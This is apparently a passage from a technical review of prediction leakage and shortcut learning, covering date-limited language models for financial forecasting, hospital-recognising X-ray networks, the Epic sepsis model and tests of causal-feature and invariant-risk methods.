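A model trained only on text from before 2015 can't have memorized a 2016 bankruptcy. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year, each on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It then compares stock forecasts from models trained only on text available at the time with forecasts from versions also trained on later text.

| Model | Return, date-limited | Return, with later text | Sharpe ratio, date-limited → with later text |
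|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-trained | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 | 3.20 → 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 → 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 → 1.46 |

Later text raised returns by about 17% for DatedGPT and 10% for PIT-4B, so most of their simulated profit didn't depend on it. The increase was 64% for the fine-tuned PIT-4B. A fourth model, ChronoGPT, performed poorly and showed no such pattern. The versions with later text could also have earned more because they were better models in general, but *DatedGPT* calls this unlikely, partly because PIT-4B's date-limited versions performed steadily from 2014 onwards.

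The main drawback of date-limited models is the computing needed to train them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that training them from scratch is expensive and ties the user to one model design. A bank that plans to use a much larger commercial model would also learn little about it by testing a small date-limited one.

The training text can contain a subtler leak. Sarkar and Vafa describe a collection of old financial news that covers only companies still operating years later. Even if all its articles predate the cutoff, the collection leaves out small companies that did badly and closed. A model trained on it would be too optimistic about small companies with poor profits, which is a serious flaw in a model meant to predict default.

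A date-limited language model also needs a chronological test split. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) compared random and chronological splits for models that predict price movements from news. The models were scored by a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A random forest using titles and articles scored 0.106 on a random split and 0.032 on later news. Market changes can cause part of such a gap, as the paper warns about a different data set, which spans the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

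### Waiting for new outcomes

Testing a model on events after its training cutoff removes the need for masking or retraining. The econometrics paper *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that economists can manage leakage through careful model choice and research design. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion and recommend using post-cutoff results as the main analysis. Many researchers instead check a large historical test against a few later cases, which are rarely enough to reveal a problem. With 100 later forecasts and a true accuracy of 60%, for example, random variation alone produces scores from about 50% to 70%.

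Backtests may need to leave a margin around a model's training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of contamination in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around its cutoff, but makes no broader claim about the model.

None of these experiments measured how often a language model has memorized a default or bankruptcy. Corporate bankruptcies seem especially easy to memorize, because newspapers report them by name and the outcome is either yes or no. Most consumer borrowers don't appear in the news, but public loan datasets such as German Credit may be in a model's training data.

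Testing a language model on outcomes it could not have seen in training also takes longer for loans than for share prices. A headline's effect on a share price is measurable the next day, but lenders commonly follow loans for 18 to 24 months to see who defaults. Even if the loans were made just after the model's training cutoff, by the time the results are in, the bank may have replaced the model with one whose training text includes them.

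## Medical models that read the hospital instead of the patient

A medical record describes the hospital as well as the patient. It shows which tests doctors ordered and which drugs they gave, and an X-ray image often shows which machine took it. These details can help predict a diagnosis or a death, so a model can score well by learning how a hospital works. Researchers have studied this problem closely in models for pneumonia, Covid-19 and sepsis, partly because they can use recorded order times and compare images from several hospitals.

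### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's data sets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still decided against using the neural networks on patients, as *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts.

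The reason was a rule that a simpler model had learned from the same data: patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that hospitals usually admitted patients with both conditions at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

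Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but 5% die in intensive care. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 11% die. If hospitals send every asthma patient to intensive care, the records show a 5% death rate for them, and a model trained on those records ranks them among the safest patients. A hospital that followed the model and sent them home would raise their death rate from 5% to 20%.

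A random test sample can't reveal the problem, because its asthma patients also went to intensive care. Records from later years or other hospitals can't either, as long as doctors treated asthma the same way. The predictions become wrong only when someone uses them to change the treatment.

Asthma does affect the risk, so it is not strictly a shortcut feature. The case is closer to that of the subprime mortgages, where credit scores were relevant but the data didn't show which applicants a loan officer had turned away.

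### How a readable model exposed the rule

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma rule too, but nobody could see it in their weights. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients or removing the asthma field. They were more worried about similar rules they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might recommend sending them home. So they chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

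Caruana and colleagues later returned to the project's data set in which most normal heart rates were missing. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died (10.9%), and has 46 inputs. They fitted an additive model with a curve for each input and ten terms that each combine two inputs. On 4,352 test patients, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression, so choosing a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data.

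The plot for asthma showed the same reduction in risk. The plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

A doctor can remove or redraw a curve in such a model. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged. Retraining without the asthma field may be less effective, because the data also record wheezing, which could partly take the place of asthma in the new model.

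The plot can show that a curve looks wrong, but not what the right curve would be. If nearly all asthma patients received intensive care, the data contain little evidence of how they would have fared without it, so doctors have to estimate that from other knowledge. Larger models are also harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained its predictions for three patients instead of examining every curve.

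### Borrowers who receive help because they look risky

Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on how someone uses the model. Caruana's 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the original pneumonia model as correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

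The same difference matters in lending. Suppose a lender phones every borrower who reports losing a job and lowers their payments for six months. Of these borrowers, 8% default, but 30% would without the help. The rate among other borrowers is 10%. A model trained on these records will associate losing a job with a slightly lower risk of default. The lender can use it to forecast next year's losses as long as the calls continue. If the lender uses it to decide whom to phone, it will stop calling people who have lost their jobs, and their default rate will rise to 30%.

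Adding a field for the phone calls would help only if some unemployed borrowers didn't get a call, because otherwise the lender would have nobody to compare with those it called. A lender could choose a few borrowers at random not to call, but Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals usually can't ethically withhold treatment this way.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from US institutions. They used 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

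The researchers split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient and used the Indiana images only for external validation. The AUCs were:

| Network trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but on each hospital's images separately it did about as well as a network trained there alone. The combined score was so high because the hospital itself predicts pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the images with pneumonia in the two collections and 20.1% of those without it. The AUC formula for a yes/no flag shows what a model could achieve by flagging every Mount Sinai image:

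(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they ranked the test images by hospital alone.

The same proportions can account for the network's 0.931. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, in 73.1% of pairs the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A network that always gives Mount Sinai images higher scores gets all these pairs right. Both images come from Mount Sinai in 18.4% of pairs and from NIH in 6.8%, and there the network has to detect pneumonia. In the other 1.7%, the hospital points the wrong way. The resulting AUC is

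0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

This shows that the network could get the combined score without detecting pneumonia any better than it did at each hospital, where its scores were much lower. It doesn't prove that the network ranked the images in exactly this way.

The network trained on both hospitals still had the highest AUC in Indiana, so its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't mean combining the data was a mistake. However, the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 images there had pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885.

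The two networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at each other's hospital, but not in Indiana. Differences in labelling could explain some of the decline. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia, even as a possibility. The software that labelled the NIH images and the people who labelled the Indiana images used a stricter standard. A model can therefore lose accuracy at a new hospital without having used a shortcut.

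### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

Covering the token would not have stopped the model from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, the model could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images could explain this.

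A hospital that trains a model only on its own images can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken in the emergency department from those taken on the inpatient wards without an error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours, with air appearing white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

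These results show that networks can recognise a hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia networks did so. Zech and colleagues tested that by assembling five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every sample, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. In the table, the column for ranking by hospital alone is calculated from the AUC formula, and the other columns show the networks' results.

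| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When both training hospitals had the same rate, the network did equally well on their images and on Indiana's. As the rates moved apart, the score on the training hospitals rose and the score in Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641. The rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from to make their predictions, because the samples were designed to differ only in those rates. The fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

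A lender that merges two companies' loan records could run a similar test. The lender would sample the loans so that both companies had the same default rate, retrain the model and see how far the AUC fell on a test sample with equal rates. A large fall would suggest that the original AUC depended on recognising which company each loan came from.

### Covid-19 images from separate sources

Zech and colleagues had to create their most extreme disease rates artificially, but early Covid-19 research produced even more extreme ones by combining image collections. In one widely used data set, almost all the positive images came from a single source, while the negative ones came from different hospitals and periods. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined this data set in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021).

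*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) summarises findings that networks relied on markers of the patient's left and right side, written annotations and patterns at the image border instead of signs of disease. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a model that only identifies the source has an AUC of 1 on a random test sample.

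The Covid-19 networks could also use several shortcuts that carried the same information, so removing one might change little because a network could switch to another. Avoiding data sources that were tied to the diagnosis worked better. It improved performance on outside images, even when it left fewer images for training.

Worse performance on new images is not enough to show that a model uses a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a Covid-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set used to develop it and 0.67 on the other. The second set ran almost a year longer, to January 2022, so changes in the patients could explain some of the difference.

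### The Epic sepsis score

External validation can catch a shortcut when hospitals differ in the pattern a model uses, but it can miss one that they all share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, and it will do well at any hospital where many of the patients have already been treated. In an emergency department, it may miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) also lists chest tubes among the features that networks use in place of disease.

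The same question applies to the sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It is a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, developed on records from three health care organisations. It regularly recalculates a patient's risk score, from 0 to 100, during a hospital stay and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

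Outside researchers began publishing tests of the model in 2021, and several found that it separated patients with and without sepsis poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest three possible reasons why Epic's own results had been better: the model used antibiotics as inputs, its outcome labels were not clinical, and it may not have suited other hospitals.

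Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a sepsis score that rises after the first dose may only reflect that suspicion. Low AUCs at new hospitals can't show whether the score relies on treatment in this way, because sicker patients or a different definition of sepsis could also lower them.

### Counting only predictions made before treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the official criteria.

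The researchers then calculated the model's performance with three different cut-offs:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, about 5% of patients with an alert had sepsis, no higher than the rate among all patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explains that test and treatment data could make a model very accurate, but these data arrive too late to help. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

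Blood culture orders seem especially informative. The AUC was 0.53 when the researchers excluded only predictions made after a culture order, and 0.61 when they excluded only those made after a fluid order. This resembles the pattern in the kidney-injury model, where the hour of a blood test partly reflected how worried the staff were.

However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of treatment signals. To imitate how alerts work, Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score recorded before the cut-off, so longer periods gave more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours and stayed for 268 hours, while other patients typically stayed for 86 hours.

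A useless model that gave every patient an independent random number every 20 minutes would have an AUC of about 0.76 if each patient were scored by their highest number. Over their whole stays, a typical patient with sepsis would receive 804 numbers and a typical patient without it 258, so the patient with sepsis would have the highest number with probability 804 / (804 + 258). If we counted only the first 5 hours for the patient with sepsis, that patient would have 15 numbers against 258, and the AUC would be about 0.05.

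Real scores change slowly, so the distortion in the study must be far smaller. It still probably raised the 0.87 and lowered the 0.62, and it may help explain why the lowest result is below chance. The model also had less information before the first order, which would make prediction harder even for a model that ignored treatment.

The model probably relied partly on doctors' suspicions, given these results and the antibiotics among its inputs. The results don't show how much of the drop this caused. A more direct test would be to delete only the antibiotics and test orders from a patient's record and recalculate the score.

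### Epic's reply and the second version

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and reported that it improved patient outcomes. Better outcomes would matter more to a hospital than the model's AUC. But they would be compatible with the Michigan findings, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion could still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act sooner.

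Epic had already released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and repeated the comparison with the doctors' first orders, counting orders for antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures, but not fluids.

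| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before doctors acted |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The small drops suggest that the second version depends much less on treatment signals. At every site, it also outperformed the first version, whose AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. However, the second version's inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

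These AUCs can't be compared directly with those in the 2024 study. Wong and colleagues included emergency patients, and at every site half the patients without sepsis left within about a day. Many of them were probably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, and their short stays gave the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Even so, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

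Doctors' decisions also affect the outcome labels. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If doctors overlooked a patient's sepsis, the patient counted as healthy, so the model could score well by predicting whom doctors would treat. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would then make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed the same after hospitals introduced the second version. This is only partly reassuring, because all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

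The official time of onset may also be too late to be a useful deadline. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. An alarm raised three hours before that point may look early in a validation study but come four hours after a doctor would have started treatment.

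The first version was still widely used long after these problems became known. Epic reported that in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### Removing a known shortcut from medical images

With sepsis, researchers can exclude predictions made after a certain time. In an X-ray, the disease and the shortcut appear in the same image, so researchers need another way to separate them. Müller and Berens compared several methods on two medical tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The shortcut was the patient's sex in the X-rays and an artificial noise pattern they had added in the eye scans.

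The researchers selected training images so that disease and shortcut matched 95% of the time. For example, most X-rays with fluid came from men and most without it came from women. They then tested the networks on each data set's standard test images and on an "inverted" set, in which the combinations that were rare in training made up 95% of the images.

The simplest remedy was *rebalancing*, which repeats the rare combinations during training. A set of 1,000 X-rays might include 475 men with fluid, 475 women without it, 25 men without it and 25 women with it. Showing the network each rare image 19 times makes all four groups equally large, so sex no longer predicts fluid.

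The other main approach, *feature disentanglement*, changes the network itself. The network summarises each image in a short list of numbers, and the researchers split this list into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The network has to predict the disease from z₁ and the shortcut from z₂, while training minimises

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Here D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets the penalty for that dependence. The researchers tried several measures, including distance correlation and mutual information, both of which are zero only when the two parts are independent. They also tried adversarial training, which penalises the network if a second classifier can identify the shortcut from its summary. The table shows the average AUCs:

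| Method | Lung fluid, standard | Lung fluid, inverted | Drusen, standard | Drusen, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

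Nearly all the methods scored 0.99 on the standard eye scans, although ordinary training had produced a network that relied heavily on the noise pattern. Those scans contained no added noise, so testing on them couldn't reveal this reliance. The inverted test did reveal it, and combining distance correlation with rebalancing raised the AUC on that test from 0.74 to 0.98.

For lung fluid, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods. Müller and Berens also checked whether they could still identify the patient's sex from the part of the summary meant for the disease. They succeeded 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing combined with distance correlation, compared with 50% by chance. Rebalancing therefore left some information about sex in the network, but the inverted AUC of 0.84 suggests that this information had little effect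 on the diagnoses.

Mutual information worked well without rebalancing, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing. Most methods helped only a little when the link between disease and shortcut was moderate, and helped more as that link became stronger.

All these methods targeted one shortcut that the researchers already knew about and had labelled in every training image. Hospital data can contain several shortcuts, and the Covid-19 networks could switch between them. Banerjee and colleagues add that most tools for evaluating and reducing such biases have been applied outside medicine, so the tools need more testing on medical models.

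Rebalancing also needs examples that break the pattern. With only 25 images of a rare combination, training repeats images of the same few patients, and the network may memorise them. If a data set has no negative images from the hospital that supplied the positive ones, there is nothing to repeat, and the researchers have to collect both kinds from the same hospital.

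## Whether models limited to causal features predict better in new settings

In tests on real data, models that use every available input usually predict at least as well in new settings as models limited to causal features. The argument for limiting a model to causal features is that it might protect against shortcuts nobody has found, while rebalancing and disentanglement remove only shortcuts that researchers already know about. If high debt makes people default in one region, for example, it should do the same in the next, even if brokers or placeholder codes change.

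### The invariance assumption

Researchers call each region, period or institution an *environment* or a *domain*. The argument for causal features assumes that, for any two environments e and e′,

Pₑ(Y | causes) = Pₑ′(Y | causes)

where Y is the outcome. The causes can become more or less common, but people with the same causes must face the same risk everywhere.

Suppose that in every region 40% of borrowers with high debt default, compared with 10% of the rest. In the North, 20% of borrowers have high debt, and in the other regions half do. About a fifth of applicants come through a broker. Using a broker has no effect on repayment, but brokers in the North attract riskier customers. The lender trains one model on debt alone and another on debt and broker use, both with loans from the North. If the two fields occur independently among defaulters and among payers, the AUCs are:

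| Region | Default rate, broker customers / others | Debt only | Debt and broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (training) | 40% / 10% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| East | 40% / 20% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| South | 25% / 25% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| West | 14% / 27% | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The broker field still improves predictions in the East, where its link with default is weaker than in the North. It makes them worse only where the link disappears or reverses.

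Theory supports limiting a model to causal features as protection against the worst case. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out the standard result that no other model has a smaller maximum error across environments in which the inputs can change by any amount. The result requires that the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and that the way those causes produce it stays the same. It doesn't imply that the causal model is best in any particular environment, and under mild changes that model can be much worse than the alternatives. In the paper's simulations, causal features gave the best results only after a strong shift.

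Loan files rarely contain every cause of default. If a lender doesn't record job security, for example, and insecure jobs are more common in one region than in another, borrowers with the same recorded causes will default at different rates in the two regions. The link between credit scores and default became unstable in a similar way when subprime lenders stopped interviewing applicants. Adding a non-causal field that tracks job security, such as the age of the oldest account, could make the model more stable.

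An input can also be stable without being a cause. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom may look different in the second population while another stays equally informative. A model that uses the causes and the stable symptom is as invariant as one limited to causes, and it can predict better.

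### Sixteen tasks with held-out groups

Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and voting. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023). Each TableShift task excludes one group of records from training, such as those from one region or for one type of patient.

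The researchers sorted the inputs using published research and, for intensive care, advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome could hardly affect it. For predicting whether someone earns at least $56,000, four of the 23 features met this definition: age, sex, race and place of birth. A broader *arguably causal* set contained 15 features, including those four and others such as education and occupation, which affect income but can also depend on it. Three features were *anti-causal*, or consequences of the outcome. One was Medicaid, the US public health insurance that people can get because their income is low.

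For each set of features, the researchers trained a range of models, including boosted trees and neural networks. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on validation records from the training groups. Then they measured accuracy on other records from those groups and on the held-out group. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

Within the margin of error, models with all the features had the highest accuracy on both kinds of test in all 16 tasks, and models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the strictly causal ones. The loss of accuracy between groups was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones in seven tasks. It was clearly smaller with the causal features only in predicting hospital deaths, because the model predicted that everyone would survive.

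The features could contribute much more to prediction in some tasks than in others. The table shows Gardner and colleagues' published results for CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, using all the features. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, calculated from the share of positive cases.

| Outcome | Held-out group | CatBoost, training groups → held-out group | Always the same answer |
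|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 83.2% → 81.4% | 67.9% → 60.2% |
| Unemployment | No high-school diploma | 97.3% → 96.2% | 96.6% → 94.8% |
| Diabetes | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people | 87.7% → 83.3% | 87.3% → 82.6% |
| Death in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 93.4% → 89.2% | 91.5% → 87.6% |
| High lead levels in children | Low-income families | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |

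For income, the features add 21 points of accuracy in New England. For lead levels they add nothing, so no set of features can do much better than another on that task, and the "16 out of 16" includes ties of this kind. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common answer, partly because the strict definition left them with so little information. For hospital deaths, it left five of 7,491 features. The arguably causal set allows a fairer comparison because it kept 1,445 of those features. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the loss of accuracy between groups did not differ significantly between that set and the full set.

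### Checking the sorting

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that some of the causal labels are probably wrong, so they removed causal features one at a time, added features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Their conclusions held in these checks and when they repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight so that a model can't score well by always predicting the more common one.

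The exception was ASSISTments, where models predict whether a pupil will answer an online exercise correctly and are tested on ten schools held out of training. Some subsets of the features gave better accuracy at the new schools than the full set, and all of those subsets lacked the field for the skill being tested, such as rounding. Removing an input did improve accuracy in a new setting, but that input is almost certainly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly.

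Algorithms that try to discover causes from the data did not help. The three that Nastl and Hardt tried rarely identified any causes. One listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

Anti-causal features, which record consequences of the outcome, gave the most surprising result. On their own, they predicted no better than a constant answer within the training groups, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly on the held-out group. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on the held-out group in all five. This finding doesn't carry over easily to lending. Many of the tasks involve predicting a person's present state, such as whether they have diabetes, so the record can already include its consequences. A lender predicts a default that hasn't happened yet, so using a field that records its consequences would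 be target leakage.

Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation for the overall result. Two regions may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, with the same outcomes for each kind. The best classifier for one region is then also the best for the other. Flexible models often come close to that classifier when they have all the features, but removing some features groups different kinds of people together. The explanation fits a region with a larger share of highly indebted borrowers, but not a software update that changes what the code −9 means.

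### Invariant risk minimisation

Instead of asking people to sort the inputs, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) tries to learn which patterns are stable. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed it in 2019. The lender first divides its training loans into environments, such as regions. A model Φ turns each application into a score, and a second step, w, turns the score into a prediction. Training then looks for a Φ for which the same w is best in every region. The usual practical version fixes w at 1 and minimises

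Σₑ Rₑ(Φ) + λ Σₑ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²

Here Rₑ is the average error in region e. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predicted risks by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error there. If it would, the model is penalized, and λ sets how heavily. For squared error, the derivative is 2 × E[Φ(Φ − Y)], where Φ is the predicted risk, Y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and E is the average over the region's loans.

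Suppose the lender in the earlier example now trains on equal numbers of loans from the North and the South:

| Model | Total error | Derivative, North | Derivative, South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt only | 0.285 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt and broker | 0.279 | −0.0047 | +0.0047 |

Ordinary training selects the second model because its error is lower. But that error would fall further if the lender raised the model's scores slightly in the North and lowered them in the South. With λ = 1,000, the penalty of 0.044 raises the second model's total to 0.323, so the debt model has the lower total.

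In this example, using debt alone is not clearly an improvement. After ordinary training on both regions, the second model already gives the broker field less weight than debt. Its AUC is 0.77 in the North, 0.70 in the South, 0.74 in the East and 0.68 in the West. Debt alone scores 0.68 in the North and 0.70 in the other three regions, so the second model does worse only in the West. Training an ordinary model on data from several regions can make it rely less on an unstable field without discarding it.

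The penalty is also an imperfect test of invariance. It checks only whether rescaling the scores would lower the loss, so it can be zero for some models that still use the broker field. Later researchers identified major failure cases of IRM and proposed several variants. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), for example, adapts the model to each environment in turn and penalises differences between the resulting losses.

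Nastl and Hardt tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training groups. None improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. The TableShift results are also unfavourable. On the nine tasks where Gardner and colleagues report results for both methods, the average accuracies are:

| Method | Training groups | Held-out group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 points |
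| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 points |

These averages are recalculated from the results for each task. Gardner and colleagues' own averages for CatBoost are 86.2% and 79.4%, because they include ASSISTments, where CatBoost lost 36 points and the researchers found it impractical to run IRM. On the nine tasks where both were run, IRM was less accurate and less stable than CatBoost, but including ASSISTments only for CatBoost makes IRM look more stable. This uneven comparison also weakens the benchmark's tentative finding that some robustness methods reduce the loss of accuracy under shift.

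One objection is that both studies chose each method's settings, including λ, by accuracy on the training groups. This favours a small penalty for the same reason that a same-source test favours a shortcut. IRM might do better if λ were chosen by leaving out one training region at a time. Neither study tested IRM on loans. Nastl and Hardt left out TableShift's only lending task, and Gardner and colleagues couldn't run IRM on it because all its training records belong to one group.

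### How much accuracy a shift can cost

That lending task uses FICO's home-equity file. Gardner and colleagues split the applicants by an outside company's risk estimate, training on one side of a score of 63 and testing on the other. They report a loss of 22.6 points of accuracy, the second largest of the 15 tasks. Losses on the other tasks range from 1.25 points for income to 34.5 for ASSISTments.

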